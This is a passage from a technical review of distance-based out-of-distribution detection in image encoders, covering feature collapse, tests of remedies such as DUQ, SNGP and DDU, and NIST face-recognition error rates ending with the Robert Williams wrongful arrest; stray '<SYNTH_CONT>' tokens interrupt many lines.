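The charge that an encoder has no reason to learn about unfamiliar classes is weaker if the encoder saw many more kinds of image during training. Müller and Hein's results let one compare networks of the same architecture with and without earlier training on ImageNet-21k. FPR@95 for Mahalanobis++ was:

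| Architecture | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k first |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 36.2% | 18.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-L | 39.7% | 30.1% |

Broader training clearly helped, but this may be partly because it included the test classes. Li and colleagues saw a sudden improvement on ImageNet-OOD among networks first trained on ImageNet-21k, the collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. The images were outside the 1,000 listed classes, but the encoder's training had already covered their classes. Li and colleagues tested the network's top class probability, but the same problem applies to distance. A rare factory defect or an object on a road may be absent from both the listed classes and the encoder's training data.

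The largest encoder that Li and colleagues tested was a version of DINOv2, trained on internet-scale data without labels. With this encoder, the oracle still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and they describe improvement with model size as extremely slow. By their measure, broad training reduces the number of indistinguishable inputs but does not eliminate them. The best detector still did much worse than the oracle, but selecting directions in the embedding using the unfamiliar images closed much of the gap. So the more immediate obstacle is knowing which parts of the embedding to use.

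Training on examples of unfamiliar data helps only if the later unfamiliar inputs resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network identified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines. Li and colleagues also tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a chosen set of unfamiliar images. Detection improved on most benchmark collections, but accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions fell by more than 10%.

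### The case for distance

With some encoders, distance rejected most unfamiliar images in published benchmarks. With ConvNeXtV2-L, Mahalanobis++ rejected 81.6% of the images in NINCO while accepting 95% of familiar ones. With the best of the 44 models, it rejected an average of 82.3% over the five collections. The method used no examples of unfamiliar data and required no change to the network's training. The argument from overlapping embeddings correctly implies that some unfamiliar inputs will be accepted, but not how many.

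The true figures may be slightly better. Müller and Hein note that most of the collections contain some images of familiar classes by mistake, and a detector that correctly accepts such an image gets a worse score. On NINCO, from which these images were removed, scaling reduced FPR@95 by an average of 10.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 over all five collections.

A system that checks its inputs before acting would often be safer with such a detector, provided that false alarms do little harm, but it may still not be safe enough. Letting through 18% of unfamiliar inputs may be acceptable in a photo archive, but would be hard to justify if the detector were a vehicle's only protection against unknown objects. Li and colleagues are right that this kind of detector does not test where an input came from, however well it scores on benchmarks. But their criticism that the whole approach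 is fundamentally flawed applies more when a designer needs a guarantee than when a designer wants a useful extra check.

### Alarms on images the classifier gets right

Covariate shifts raise a further problem because a good classifier should cope with many of them. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested the nearest-neighbour score on radar images of ten classes of target. They trained networks on simulated images with heavy random noise added, which made the networks more accurate on real images. They set the threshold so that about 1% of images like the training data would raise an alarm. The table gives the range over four of their networks with k = 1.

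| Images | Share flagged as unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.3–1.6% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48.3–92.0% |
| Real, at similar angles | 15.8–32.1% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 81.6–95.6% |
| Photographs of objects, or pure noise | 100% |

The detector worked perfectly on the far shifts in the last row. But it flagged many of the clean simulated images, which the networks classified very accurately, and far fewer of the real images at similar angles, where the networks made more mistakes. On the images from a steeper angle, the network with the most alarms was also the most accurate of the four.

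An image without noise is unlike the training images, so the alarms were correct in that sense, but they were poor warnings of error. Rejecting every flagged image would have discarded up to 92% of a set that the classifier handled well and kept most of a set that it handled less well. Before choosing a threshold, a designer has to decide whether the alarm should detect new conditions or likely mistakes.

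### Shifts that nobody included

Familiar data determine a detector's threshold, but the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts can be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on which ones arrive. A benchmark estimates that share for the image collections it includes, and testing more images from those collections makes only those estimates more precise.

The choice of collections can determine which detector performs better. In Sun and colleagues' test of an ordinary ImageNet network, nearest neighbours had an average FPR@95 of 54.7%, compared with 58.4% for the energy score, which uses the network's class scores. The nearest-neighbour average included 10.9% on Textures and 78.2% on Places, a collection of scenes. Without Textures, the energy score would have the better average, at 60.0% compared with 68.9% for nearest neighbours.

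Statistical methods can't fix this, because the collections are not a random sample of the shifts a system will meet. Researchers picked them because they were available, easy to label and different enough from ImageNet to be interesting. A car may meet fallen cargo, flooded roads and people in costume, but iNaturalist and Textures don't represent these in any known proportion. An engineer can add photographs of all three to the test and learn how the detector handles them, but the result still gives no error rate for kinds of object that nobody thought to include.

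## Measurements of feature collapse and tests of its remedies

A detector may accept unfamiliar inputs because of feature collapse, in which the encoder gives clearly different inputs nearly the same embedding. A benchmark that counts the accepted inputs doesn't show whether collapse is the cause, but researchers can look for signs of it by measuring how many directions the embeddings vary in and how much they vary within each class. Several groups have tried to prevent collapse by changing how they train the encoder, with mixed results.

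### Why training for labels discards information

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, explain feature collapse with a linear encoder. In a simplified version of their example, each training input has two coordinates. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is unrelated to the class. The encoder computes z = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, and training adds a penalty proportional to a₁² + a₂². A nonzero a₁ helps separate the classes, but a nonzero a₂ only increases the penalty, so the best value of a₂ is zero. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 50) then have the same embedding, even if no training input had a second coordinate near 50.

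The problem should be worst when all the training images come from a single domain. Tissue slides from one microscope share a look that doesn't help to tell one type of tissue from another. The classification loss therefore doesn't train the encoder to represent that look, even though it distinguishes a slide from a photograph of a street. ImageNet classes look very different from one another, so training on their labels preserves more information about an image's general look.

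The argument is exact only for the linear model. A deep network may keep information that it doesn't need, so researchers have to measure how much it discards.

### Neural collapse and effective rank

In 2020, Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse, an extreme form of feature collapse. Late in training, the embeddings of each class converge on the class mean, and the means move until they are all equally far apart. Three such means form an equilateral triangle, which fits in a plane, and C means need C − 1 dimensions. A fully collapsed road-sign encoder with 43 classes would use only 42 of its 128 embedding dimensions, and its 19,000 reference photographs would map to only 43 distinct points.

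To measure how close an encoder is to this state, Yang and colleagues split the covariance matrix of the embeddings into two parts:

Σ = Σ_between + Σ_within

The between-class part of the covariance Σ describes how the class means vary around the overall mean, and the within-class part, Σ_within, describes how embeddings vary around their own class means. The within-class share, ρ = tr(Σ_within)/tr(Σ), is the within-class variance summed over all directions, divided by the total variance summed the same way. It is zero under full neural collapse. Suppose two equally common classes have means −1 and 1 on a line, and each has variance 0.25 around its mean. The between-class variance is 1 and the total is 1.25, so ρ is 0.2.

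The second measure, effective rank, estimates how many directions the embeddings use. If pᵢ is the share of total variance in the i-th principal direction,

r = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

### Encoders trained on one kind of image

Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks, whose embeddings have 2,048 numbers, on eight image collections. They withheld about a third of the classes in each collection to test the detector on unseen classes from the same domain. They also tested it on images from other domains, including digits, textures, scenes and chest X-rays.

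Their FPR@95 is the share of familiar images that the detector rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, which reverses the usual definition. Lower values are still better. The last two columns of the table give this figure for images from other domains.

| Collection | Training classes | Effective rank | Within-class share | FPR@95, nearest neighbours | FPR@95, Mahalanobis |
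|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 0.9% | 13.3% | 12.7% |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 2.8% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 2.0% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 7.2% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 65.1% | 33.9% | 30.2% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 6.5% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 77.2% | 31.8% | 14.5% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 89.5% | 60.4% | 46.5% |

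Yang and colleagues call collapse severe when the effective rank is close to the number of training classes, as it was for the first six collections. The colon encoder, for example, used only about five of its 2,048 directions. They attribute the higher ranks for waste and rocks to the variety of images within each class. These two collections also had few training images (2,310 and 1,245), but so did yoga (2,307), whose effective rank was close to its number of classes.

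The severity label depends heavily on the number of classes. An effective rank of 65 counts as severe collapse for the food encoder, while 79 counts as mild collapse for the waste encoder. The two measures give conflicting results for yoga. Nearly two thirds of the variance lay within classes, so the classes had not shrunk to points, but the variation was confined to a few directions.

Detection was no worse in the cases of severe collapse. The nearest-neighbour score wrongly rejected an average of 31% of familiar images in the six severe cases and 46% in the two mild ones. The collections differ in too many ways to conclude that collapse is harmless, but effective rank alone is evidently a poor predictor of detector performance.

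### A theorem about lost distances

Yang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why distance fails. Let P project an embedding onto the class subspace, which consists of the few directions with the most variance, and write z⊥ for the part of z that the projection removes. They assume that this part is small on average:

E[‖z⊥‖²] ≤ τ²

They also assume that familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ mainly in directions where familiar embeddings vary little. If S is the distance to the k-th nearest stored embedding, the theorem states that

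W₁(S(familiar), S(unfamiliar)) ≤ Lε + 4Lτ²

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which the scores in one group must change to match the distribution of the other. If every unfamiliar score is 0.1 higher than its familiar counterpart, W₁ is 0.1. The constant L is at most 1, and ε measures how far the two groups differ inside the class subspace. If the groups' embeddings are similar inside that subspace and have little length outside it, their scores will have nearly the same distribution.

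The proof first replaces each distance with the distance between projections, which changes the value little because the removed parts are short. It then bounds the remaining difference inside the subspace by ε. Finally, it uses the fact that moving an embedding by some amount changes its distance to the k-th neighbour by at most that amount.

These steps don't fit together correctly, because the 4τ² comes from a lemma about squared distances, but the score is an ordinary distance. For an ordinary distance, the first step supports only an error of order τ. The stated bound fails in a simple case. Suppose neural collapse is complete, so every familiar embedding lies on its class mean, and every unfamiliar embedding is 0.1 from a class mean, in a direction outside the class subspace. Then ε is 0 and τ is 0.1, so the theorem limits W₁ to 0.04. But the familiar scores are all 0 and the unfamiliar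 scores are all 0.1, so W₁ is 0.1.

In this example, the neighbour score also detects every unfamiliar input with any threshold between 0 and 0.1, so even a corrected bound would not prove that detection fails. Detection depends on how much the familiar and unfamiliar scores overlap, and a small gap between them is enough if the familiar scores vary even less. Multiplying all embeddings by 0.001 would shrink W₁ by the same factor without changing any ranking.

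Yang and colleagues describe their bounds as diagnostic and don't claim they are tight. Their analysis is useful for the mechanism it identifies, which is that Euclidean distance gives little weight to a difference that is small compared with ordinary variation. They apply a similar argument to scores based on class probabilities, because the final layer of a collapsed network also responds mainly to the class subspace. These scores did worse than distance in their tests. The network's top probability had an average FPR@95 of 51.3% on other domains, compared with 35.0% for nearest neighbours.

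### Signal in the suppressed directions

The proof also assumes that embeddings of unfamiliar inputs have little length outside the class subspace. Yang and colleagues found that this length was greater on average for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones in 38 of 40 training runs. These averages don't show how much the two groups overlap, but the suppressed directions evidently still carried information about unfamiliar inputs.

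A score that rescales each direction by the spread of familiar embeddings could use the information left in a suppressed direction. Suppose familiar embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.1 in a class direction and 0.001 in a suppressed one, and an unfamiliar image differs from its nearest class mean by 0.1 in the class direction and 0.01 in the suppressed one. The difference in the suppressed direction increases the Euclidean distance by only 0.5%, but it adds (0.01/0.001)² = 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. For a typical familiar image, each direction adds about 1.

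Yang and colleagues argue that the Mahalanobis distance fails too, because engineers usually add a small constant to every variance to keep the calculation stable, but whether it fails depends on the size of that constant. With a constant of 0.001, the suppressed direction in this example contributes only 0.1, but with 0.0000001 it contributes 91.

Their results support the more hopeful reading. The Mahalanobis distance beat nearest neighbours on all eight collections. The gap was widest for kidney tissue, where the Mahalanobis distance scored 3.7% and nearest neighbours 31.5%, even though collapse was severe there. ViM, a score that directly uses the length outside the main directions, scored 5.0% on the same collection. The encoder had compressed the difference between kidney slides and other images without erasing it.

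This recovery didn't extend to unseen types of kidney tissue. Catching 95% of those meant rejecting 91% of familiar slides with the Mahalanobis score and 93% with the neighbour score. Rescaling can't help when two inputs have exactly the same embedding, but these figures don't show whether that caused the failure here. Finding out would require something like the oracle test, which trains a classifier on both groups.

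### Learning from a broader encoder

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, teacher-guided training, uses DINOv2 to keep the encoder from discarding so much. DINOv2 is the teacher and the encoder in training is the student. The method works as follows:

1. Compute the teacher's embedding of every training image, and the mean for each class.
2. Subtract the overall mean from each embedding, and remove the directions in which the class means differ. If two class means differ only in the first coordinate, (0.8, 0.3, −0.2) becomes (0, 0.3, −0.2).
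3. Train the student to classify images, and add a small network that must predict the teacher's remaining vector from the student's embedding. The extra loss is 1 minus the cosine between the prediction and the target.
4. Discard the teacher and the small network after training, so the finished system runs no slower.

The student can reduce the extra loss only by keeping information that its labels don't require. But the training images come from one domain, so the loss doesn't directly control where the student places images from other domains in the embedding.

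The table shows the average FPR@95 over the eight collections. For comparison, it includes supervised contrastive training, a form of metric learning that pulls images of the same class together.

| Encoder and score | Other domains | Unseen classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbours | 35.0% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-50 with teacher, nearest neighbours | 22.7% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50 with contrastive training, nearest neighbours | 44.4% | 64.7% |
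| DINOv2 trained further on the labels, Mahalanobis | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2 unchanged, Mahalanobis | 1.09% | 81.21% |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement for nearest neighbours on other domains as 12.87 points, but its table shows a fall from 34.98% to 22.71%, which is 12.27 points. The separate results for the eight collections match the table. For the Mahalanobis distance, the reported improvement is 11.61 points, but the separate results average 22.5% before and 15.6% after, an improvement of about 7 points. Even so, the neighbour score improved on all eight collections, most on satellite images, where it fell from 31.4% to 4.7%.

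It helped much less with unseen classes, where the average improved by only two points and the neighbour score worsened on four of the eight collections. Stronger guidance can also make detection worse. On satellite images, raising the weight of the extra loss from 0.5 to 2 increased the Mahalanobis score's FPR@95 on unseen classes from 37.5% to 48.7%.

Yang and colleagues say that detection improved in proportion to effective rank, but across the eight collections the correlation between the gain in rank and the improvement in the neighbour score is only about 0.3. The rank for yoga rose tenfold, from 4.5 to 47.0, but the neighbour score improved by less than six points. For satellite images, the rank only doubled and the score improved by 27 points. The student may have improved because of what DINOv2 had learned about images in general, and the higher rank may be only a side effect. A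 control with a less informed teacher could help to test this.

The two DINOv2 rows are the clearest evidence that training for labels discards information. Training the network on one domain's labels raised its FPR@95 on other domains from 1.09% to 22.3%. This training also improved detection of unseen classes, where the unchanged DINOv2 did worst, with an FPR@95 of 81.21%. To catch 95% of images from unseen classes, the unchanged network would have to reject about four in five familiar images, and on colon slides it would have to reject all of them. Its AUROC on those slides was 0.29, so unseen tissue usually scored as more familiar than known tissue.

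According to Yang and colleagues, DINOv2 fails here because its embeddings carry no information that separates the classes. That is too strong as a general claim, since simple classifiers built on DINOv2 embeddings identify most ImageNet photographs correctly. The embeddings may hold the information in directions that the Mahalanobis score doesn't emphasise. An engineer who adopts DINOv2 to avoid collapse should still expect a detector that uses distance alone to miss many new classes within a narrow domain.

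Training on broad data doesn't rule out feature collapse either. Tong and colleagues reported in 2024 that CLIP gives nearly identical embeddings to some pairs of visibly different images. If a reference set contained one image of such a pair, the other would score as familiar by its distance to that neighbour.

### Pulling each class closer together

If collapse harms detection, deliberately tightening the classes should make detection worse. Centre loss tightens them by penalising the squared distance between each embedding and the centre of its class. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested its effect on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The detector combined the Mahalanobis distance with two other signals through a small network trained with house numbers and random noise as examples of unfamiliar images.

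Centre loss made the classes more compact, raising the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them from 2.5 to 7.5. It also slightly raised classification accuracy, from 93.1% to 93.4%. But average AUROC over house numbers, unfamiliar objects and noise was lower with centre loss (0.9366) than without it (0.9483).

This is weak evidence because Ray trained the version without centre loss only once. Ray trained the version with centre loss five times, and average AUROC ranged from 0.9209 to 0.9448. The single run without centre loss scored higher than all five, but if centre loss had no effect, that run would still have a one-in-six chance of scoring highest.

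The results for unfamiliar objects are more convincing. These images came from 50 CIFAR-100 classes that the small network had not trained on. AUROC was 0.9079 without centre loss, while the five runs with it averaged 0.8930, with a standard deviation of 0.0039. The difference is almost four standard deviations, though there was only one run without centre loss. Ray suggests that tight clusters leave less room between classes or make the covariance matrix unreliable, but did not test either explanation.

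The study also compared embeddings from different layers. With centre loss, the detector's average AUROC was 0.9270 using only the last layer and 0.9366 using an earlier layer as well. The difference is about the size of the variation between runs, but it fits the idea that earlier layers keep details that the last one discards.

### How bi-Lipschitz remedies work

Other remedies, including DUQ, SNGP and DDU, aim for a bi-Lipschitz bound to keep the encoder from shrinking distances too much. DUQ measures uncertainty by the distance to the nearest class centroid. SNGP, by Liu, Padhy and colleagues, replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain far from its data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* introduced DDU, which fits a Gaussian distribution to each class after training and treats inputs in low-density regions as unfamiliar.

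DUQ uses a gradient penalty. At each training image, it computes the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input and penalises gradient lengths above or below a target. With a target of 1 and a penalty of (length − 1)², a length of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.64 and a length of 3 gives a penalty of 4. The calculation is slow because training must differentiate the gradient again.

The penalty also doesn't guarantee a lower bound on distances in the embedding. An encoder that keeps only the first of two coordinates has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so its penalty is zero, but it maps inputs that differ only in the second coordinate to the same point.

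SNGP and DDU use spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. The method divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. For example, a matrix that multiplies two coordinates by 4 and 0.5 has a largest singular value of 4, so after division it multiplies them by 1 and 0.125.

This step limits only stretching. The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + g(x). If g stretches distances by at most a factor c below 1, the triangle inequality gives

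(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

The block can't map two different inputs to the same output, because g can cancel at most a fraction c of the difference between them. But the limits on how much each block can shrink or stretch a distance multiply across blocks. With c = 0.5 and ten blocks, the network may shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size or stretch it to about 58 times that size. The guarantee fails at any layer that outputs fewer values than it receives, since such a layer must map some different inputs to the same output.

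### Comparative tests of DUQ, SNGP and DDU

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* compares the methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The figures are AUROC scores for three sets of unfamiliar images, averaged over 25 runs.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
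| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Five networks combined, entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU did about as well as an ensemble of five networks, with a fraction of the computation. DUQ did worse than the entropy of an ordinary network's class probabilities, so its gradient penalty and distances to centroids were not enough to improve detection.

On ImageNet-O, a difficult set of images unfamiliar to networks trained on ImageNet, DDU had a larger lead over entropy, but both scored much lower. DDU's AUROC was 0.594 with a ResNet-50 and 0.632 with a wider network, compared with 0.507 and 0.504 for entropy. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections and did not use spectral normalisation, DDU's AUROC was 0.517, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* takes the weak VGG-16 results as support for the bi-Lipschitz constraint. But the networks differ in other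 ways, and the paper acknowledges that residual connections may help even without spectral normalisation.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* reports a different test, of whether uncertainty predicts mistakes when conditions change. Here AUROC is the chance that a wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a correct one. The first two columns of the table use photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. In the third, networks trained on simulated midday driving had to label every pixel in scenes with a lower sun or with rain.

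| Method | CIFAR-10, damaged | Street photographs, damaged | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| Several networks combined | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.863 |

DDU, the best single-network method in the first comparison, was the worst here. In simulated driving, its wrong answers tended to have slightly lower uncertainty than its correct ones. DUQ scored 0.773 on damaged CIFAR-10 images and failed to train on the street scenes. The paper concludes that SNGP consistently outperforms ordinary entropy, but in simulated driving the two performed practically equally.

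These results are compatible because a scene at dusk, like the clean radar images, may be unlike the training data even where the network labels it correctly. The driving test also ranked mistakes by density alone, whereas *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* recommends density for detecting unfamiliar inputs and entropy for detecting ambiguous familiar ones.

### Pixel distance and meaning

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* tests whether strengthening the bi-Lipschitz constraint improves these methods' uncertainty estimates, as it should if the constraint is the source of their success. The test uses images of handwritten digits that are gradually rotated. Stronger regularisation was associated with worse estimates for DUQ (rank correlation −0.83) and, less strongly, for DDU (−0.43), but with better estimates for SNGP (0.61).

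The paper suggests that the cause is the problem already described for traffic signs, that pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a traffic-sign encoder must keep the distance between any two embeddings to at least a tenth of the pixel distance between their images. If a foreign sign differs from a stored one by 0.5 in 100 of the photograph's 27,648 values, their pixel distance is 5, so their embeddings must be at least 0.5 apart. If the stored sign at dusk is darker by 0.2 in every value, the pixel distance is about 33, so its embedding must move at least 3.3. The minimum distance for the familiar sign in poor light is therefore almost seven times that for the foreign sign. A stronger lower bound would increase both minimum distances without changing their order.

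One alternative, MIR, makes the network keep information without choosing a distance in advance. It adds a second network to rebuild the input from the embedding, so the encoder can't discard everything that the labels don't need. In the test with rotated digits, stronger regularisation went with better estimates for MIR (rank correlation 0.96). But in simulated driving, MIR predicted mistakes less well than the entropy of an ordinary network, with an AUROC of 0.744 compared with 0.854.

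## Field records and audits of faces, image fingerprints and tissue slides

Face recognition is one of the few uses of learned distance with both large independent tests and a public record of mistakes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested hundreds of algorithms, and the best rarely fail on good portraits. Court cases document the mistakes that can follow when police treat a resemblance as an identification. The record for image fingerprints and tissue slides is smaller. Apple dropped its image-fingerprint system before launch, and researchers have audited tissue-slide encoders by checking which slides they place close together.

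### Verification and search

Face recognition covers two tasks. Verification compares one photograph with one other, as when a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. Search compares one photograph, called the probe, with every face in a stored gallery. In both tasks, the system computes a similarity score that is higher when the embeddings of two faces are closer. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines two error rates for each task:

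| | Verification | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Different people match | False match rate: share of comparisons between two people that pass the threshold | False positive identification rate: share of searches for people outside the gallery that return anyone |
| The same person is missed | False non-match rate: share of comparisons of one person's photographs that fall below the threshold | False negative identification rate: share of searches for people in the gallery that don't return them |

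Search is harder because, in a gallery of millions, a high score for just one wrong face is enough to cause a false alarm.

The best face recognition algorithms make few errors on good photographs. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that in February 2023 an algorithm from Idemia was right 99.88% of the time in NIST's mugshot test with 12 million faces. Biometric Update explained a year later that NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.3% of searches for people outside the gallery wrongly return a match. If a search amounts to 12 million independent comparisons, two different people pass that threshold about once in four billion comparisons. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from NEC missed 0.15% of people at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%.

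These results are the best evidence that a learned distance can work on a very large scale. The encoder separates millions of people, most of whom were presumably absent from its training data, using one distance and one threshold. The road-sign and animal benchmarks all have far fewer than 12 million classes.

However, the results depend on the quality of the photographs. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. NIST reports that leading algorithms have since become more tolerant of poor images.

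### What a similarity score means

A similarity score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person. Each developer chooses its own scale, which may run from 0 to 1 or from 300 to 10,000, and a new version of an algorithm may use a different one. Grother, who works on NIST's evaluations, illustrates this with scores from four algorithms for photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart:

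| Algorithm | Score | False match rate at that score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | below 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | below 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 1 in 500 | Failed match |
| Cogent, 2014 | 2521 | about 1 in 2 | Failed match |

NEC's 0.562 is higher than Paravision's 0.4118 but is much weaker evidence. The third column makes the two comparable by giving the share of pairs of different people that would score at least as high. This share is not the probability that the match is wrong, which also depends on how many of the people searched for are in the gallery.

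If a stadium checks 50,000 visitors for a handful of banned people, and 0.3% of ordinary visitors trigger a match, the roughly 150 false matches will far outnumber the correct ones. With the same algorithm and threshold, nearly all matches would be correct at an airport gate where nearly every traveller is on the passenger list.

### The effect of gallery size

If a comparison between two different people matches with probability p, and the gallery holds N faces, a search for someone outside the gallery returns Np false matches on average. Assuming independent comparisons, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a false match rate of one in a million, the results are:

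| Faces in the gallery | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

A false match rate of one in a million per comparison would be excellent for unlocking a phone, but in a gallery of 10 million it gives an average of ten wrong candidates per search. To reduce the chance of any false match in a search to 0.1%, the designer would need a rate of one in ten billion per comparison.

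This arithmetic treats all comparisons as alike, but some pairs of people resemble each other far more than others do, and a face whose embedding is a hub could match an unusual number of probes. NIST adds that some algorithms arrange the gallery in a graph and follow links towards similar faces instead of comparing the probe with every face, while others adjust each score according to the rest of the gallery. For some of these algorithms, the false alarm rate stays nearly flat as the gallery grows. The formula gives a sensible first estimate, but an operator has to test the actual search system.

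### One threshold for different groups of people

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches depend strongly on image quality. The miss rate rises when photographs of dark-skinned people are underexposed, or when nobody adjusts the camera for very tall or short people. False matches occur mainly because two people's faces are alike, and they occur even in pristine photographs.

False match rates also differ between groups of people, often by a large factor. NIST shows results for one algorithm at a single threshold on well-controlled portraits. The last column of the table gives the expected number of false matches when searching a gallery of 10,000 people from the same group at that threshold.

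| Group | False match rate | Expected false matches among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20–35 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.6 |
| Kenyan women aged up to 20 | 1 in 200 | 50 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 | 139 |

The nominal false match rate at this threshold was 3 in 100,000. An operator would choose a stricter threshold for a large search, which would reduce all three numbers, though not necessarily the gap between them.

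The common-scale assumption fails here. NIST explains that an algorithm can shift the scores of a whole group, for example because its training data included too few people from that group. A system normally has one fixed threshold, because it can't change its settings according to who is in the photograph.

NIST also measured the effect in searches, using a gallery of about 350,000 people born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa or Eastern Europe. It set the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women outside the gallery returned someone. In one example it highlights, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40% of searches. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high.

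Part of this difference comes from the gallery. It held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women, so a search for an East Asian woman had more chances of finding a lookalike. False matches between groups were rare, so dividing each group's rate by its number of women in the gallery gives an approximate rate per comparison. The East Asian and West African rates are then similar, at about 60 and 50 times the East European rate, instead of 200 and 19 times.

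The make-up of a gallery can also put most of the errors on a minority. In a simplified example from NIST, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Women falsely match other women once in 100,000 comparisons, men falsely match other men once in 10 million, and the two sexes never match each other. A thousand searches for each sex then give about 200 false matches for women and 8 for men, so 96% of the errors involve women, who make up a fifth of the gallery.

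Another algorithm in NIST's results had smaller gaps, with every group's false alarm rate within three times the rate for East European women. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest false alarm rate, though the system then misses more true matches in every group.

Critics have objected that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. NIST accepts that it can't test every kind of poor image, but replies that false match rates differ between groups even on good ones. Poor images may widen or narrow the gaps, depending on the algorithm. The reply is convincing about false matches, but it doesn't show how accurate these systems are on the blurred security video that police often have to use.

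### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018, someone stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Facial recognition software flagged Robert Williams's driver's licence photograph as a likely match for a man on the store's security video, according to FindBiometrics' *Detroit Police Change FRT Policies After Wrongful Arrest Settlement*. A loss-prevention worker then wrongly picked Williams's photograph from a set of six. Police arrested Williams at his home in 2020. Metro Times reports that the accusation was based on two blurry surveillance photographs.

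Investigators treated "likely match" as if it meant that Williams was probably the thief, but a search result doesn't support that inference. NIST explains that police searches have traditionally used no threshold and returned a fixed number of the most similar faces. Such a search always ranks some face first, even if the resemblance is weak. If the person in the video isn't in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, so the false positive rate is 100%.

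The photo line-up added less evidence than an independent identification would have. The software had picked Williams out of a large gallery because his photograph resembled the man in the video. Anyone who then compared the video with six photographs, as the worker did, would be likely to choose Williams because of the same resemblance, whether or not he was guilty.

Williams sued in April 2021, alleging that a detective had misled the magistrate by omitting information from the warrant application and that the city had no policy on facial recognition at the time, according to ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. In a statement printed in FOX 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement*, the police department said that general policies on technology, suspect identification and arrests had applied. Both accounts can be true, since a general policy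 on technology may not cover how to read a face match.

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 in a June 2024 settlement, as CBS News' *Detroit will pay $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports. According to the ACLU of Michigan, the new rules bar police from arresting someone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. Police may hold a line-up only if independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. Officers must be trained on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

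The police department had already tightened its own rules. It now requires three sign-offs before investigators can use a match, and it treats the match only as a tip. These changes stop police from drawing a conclusion that the distances can't support, though they don't make the distances more accurate. The ban on line-ups directly addresses the problem of counting one resemblance twice.

### Errors that nobody counts

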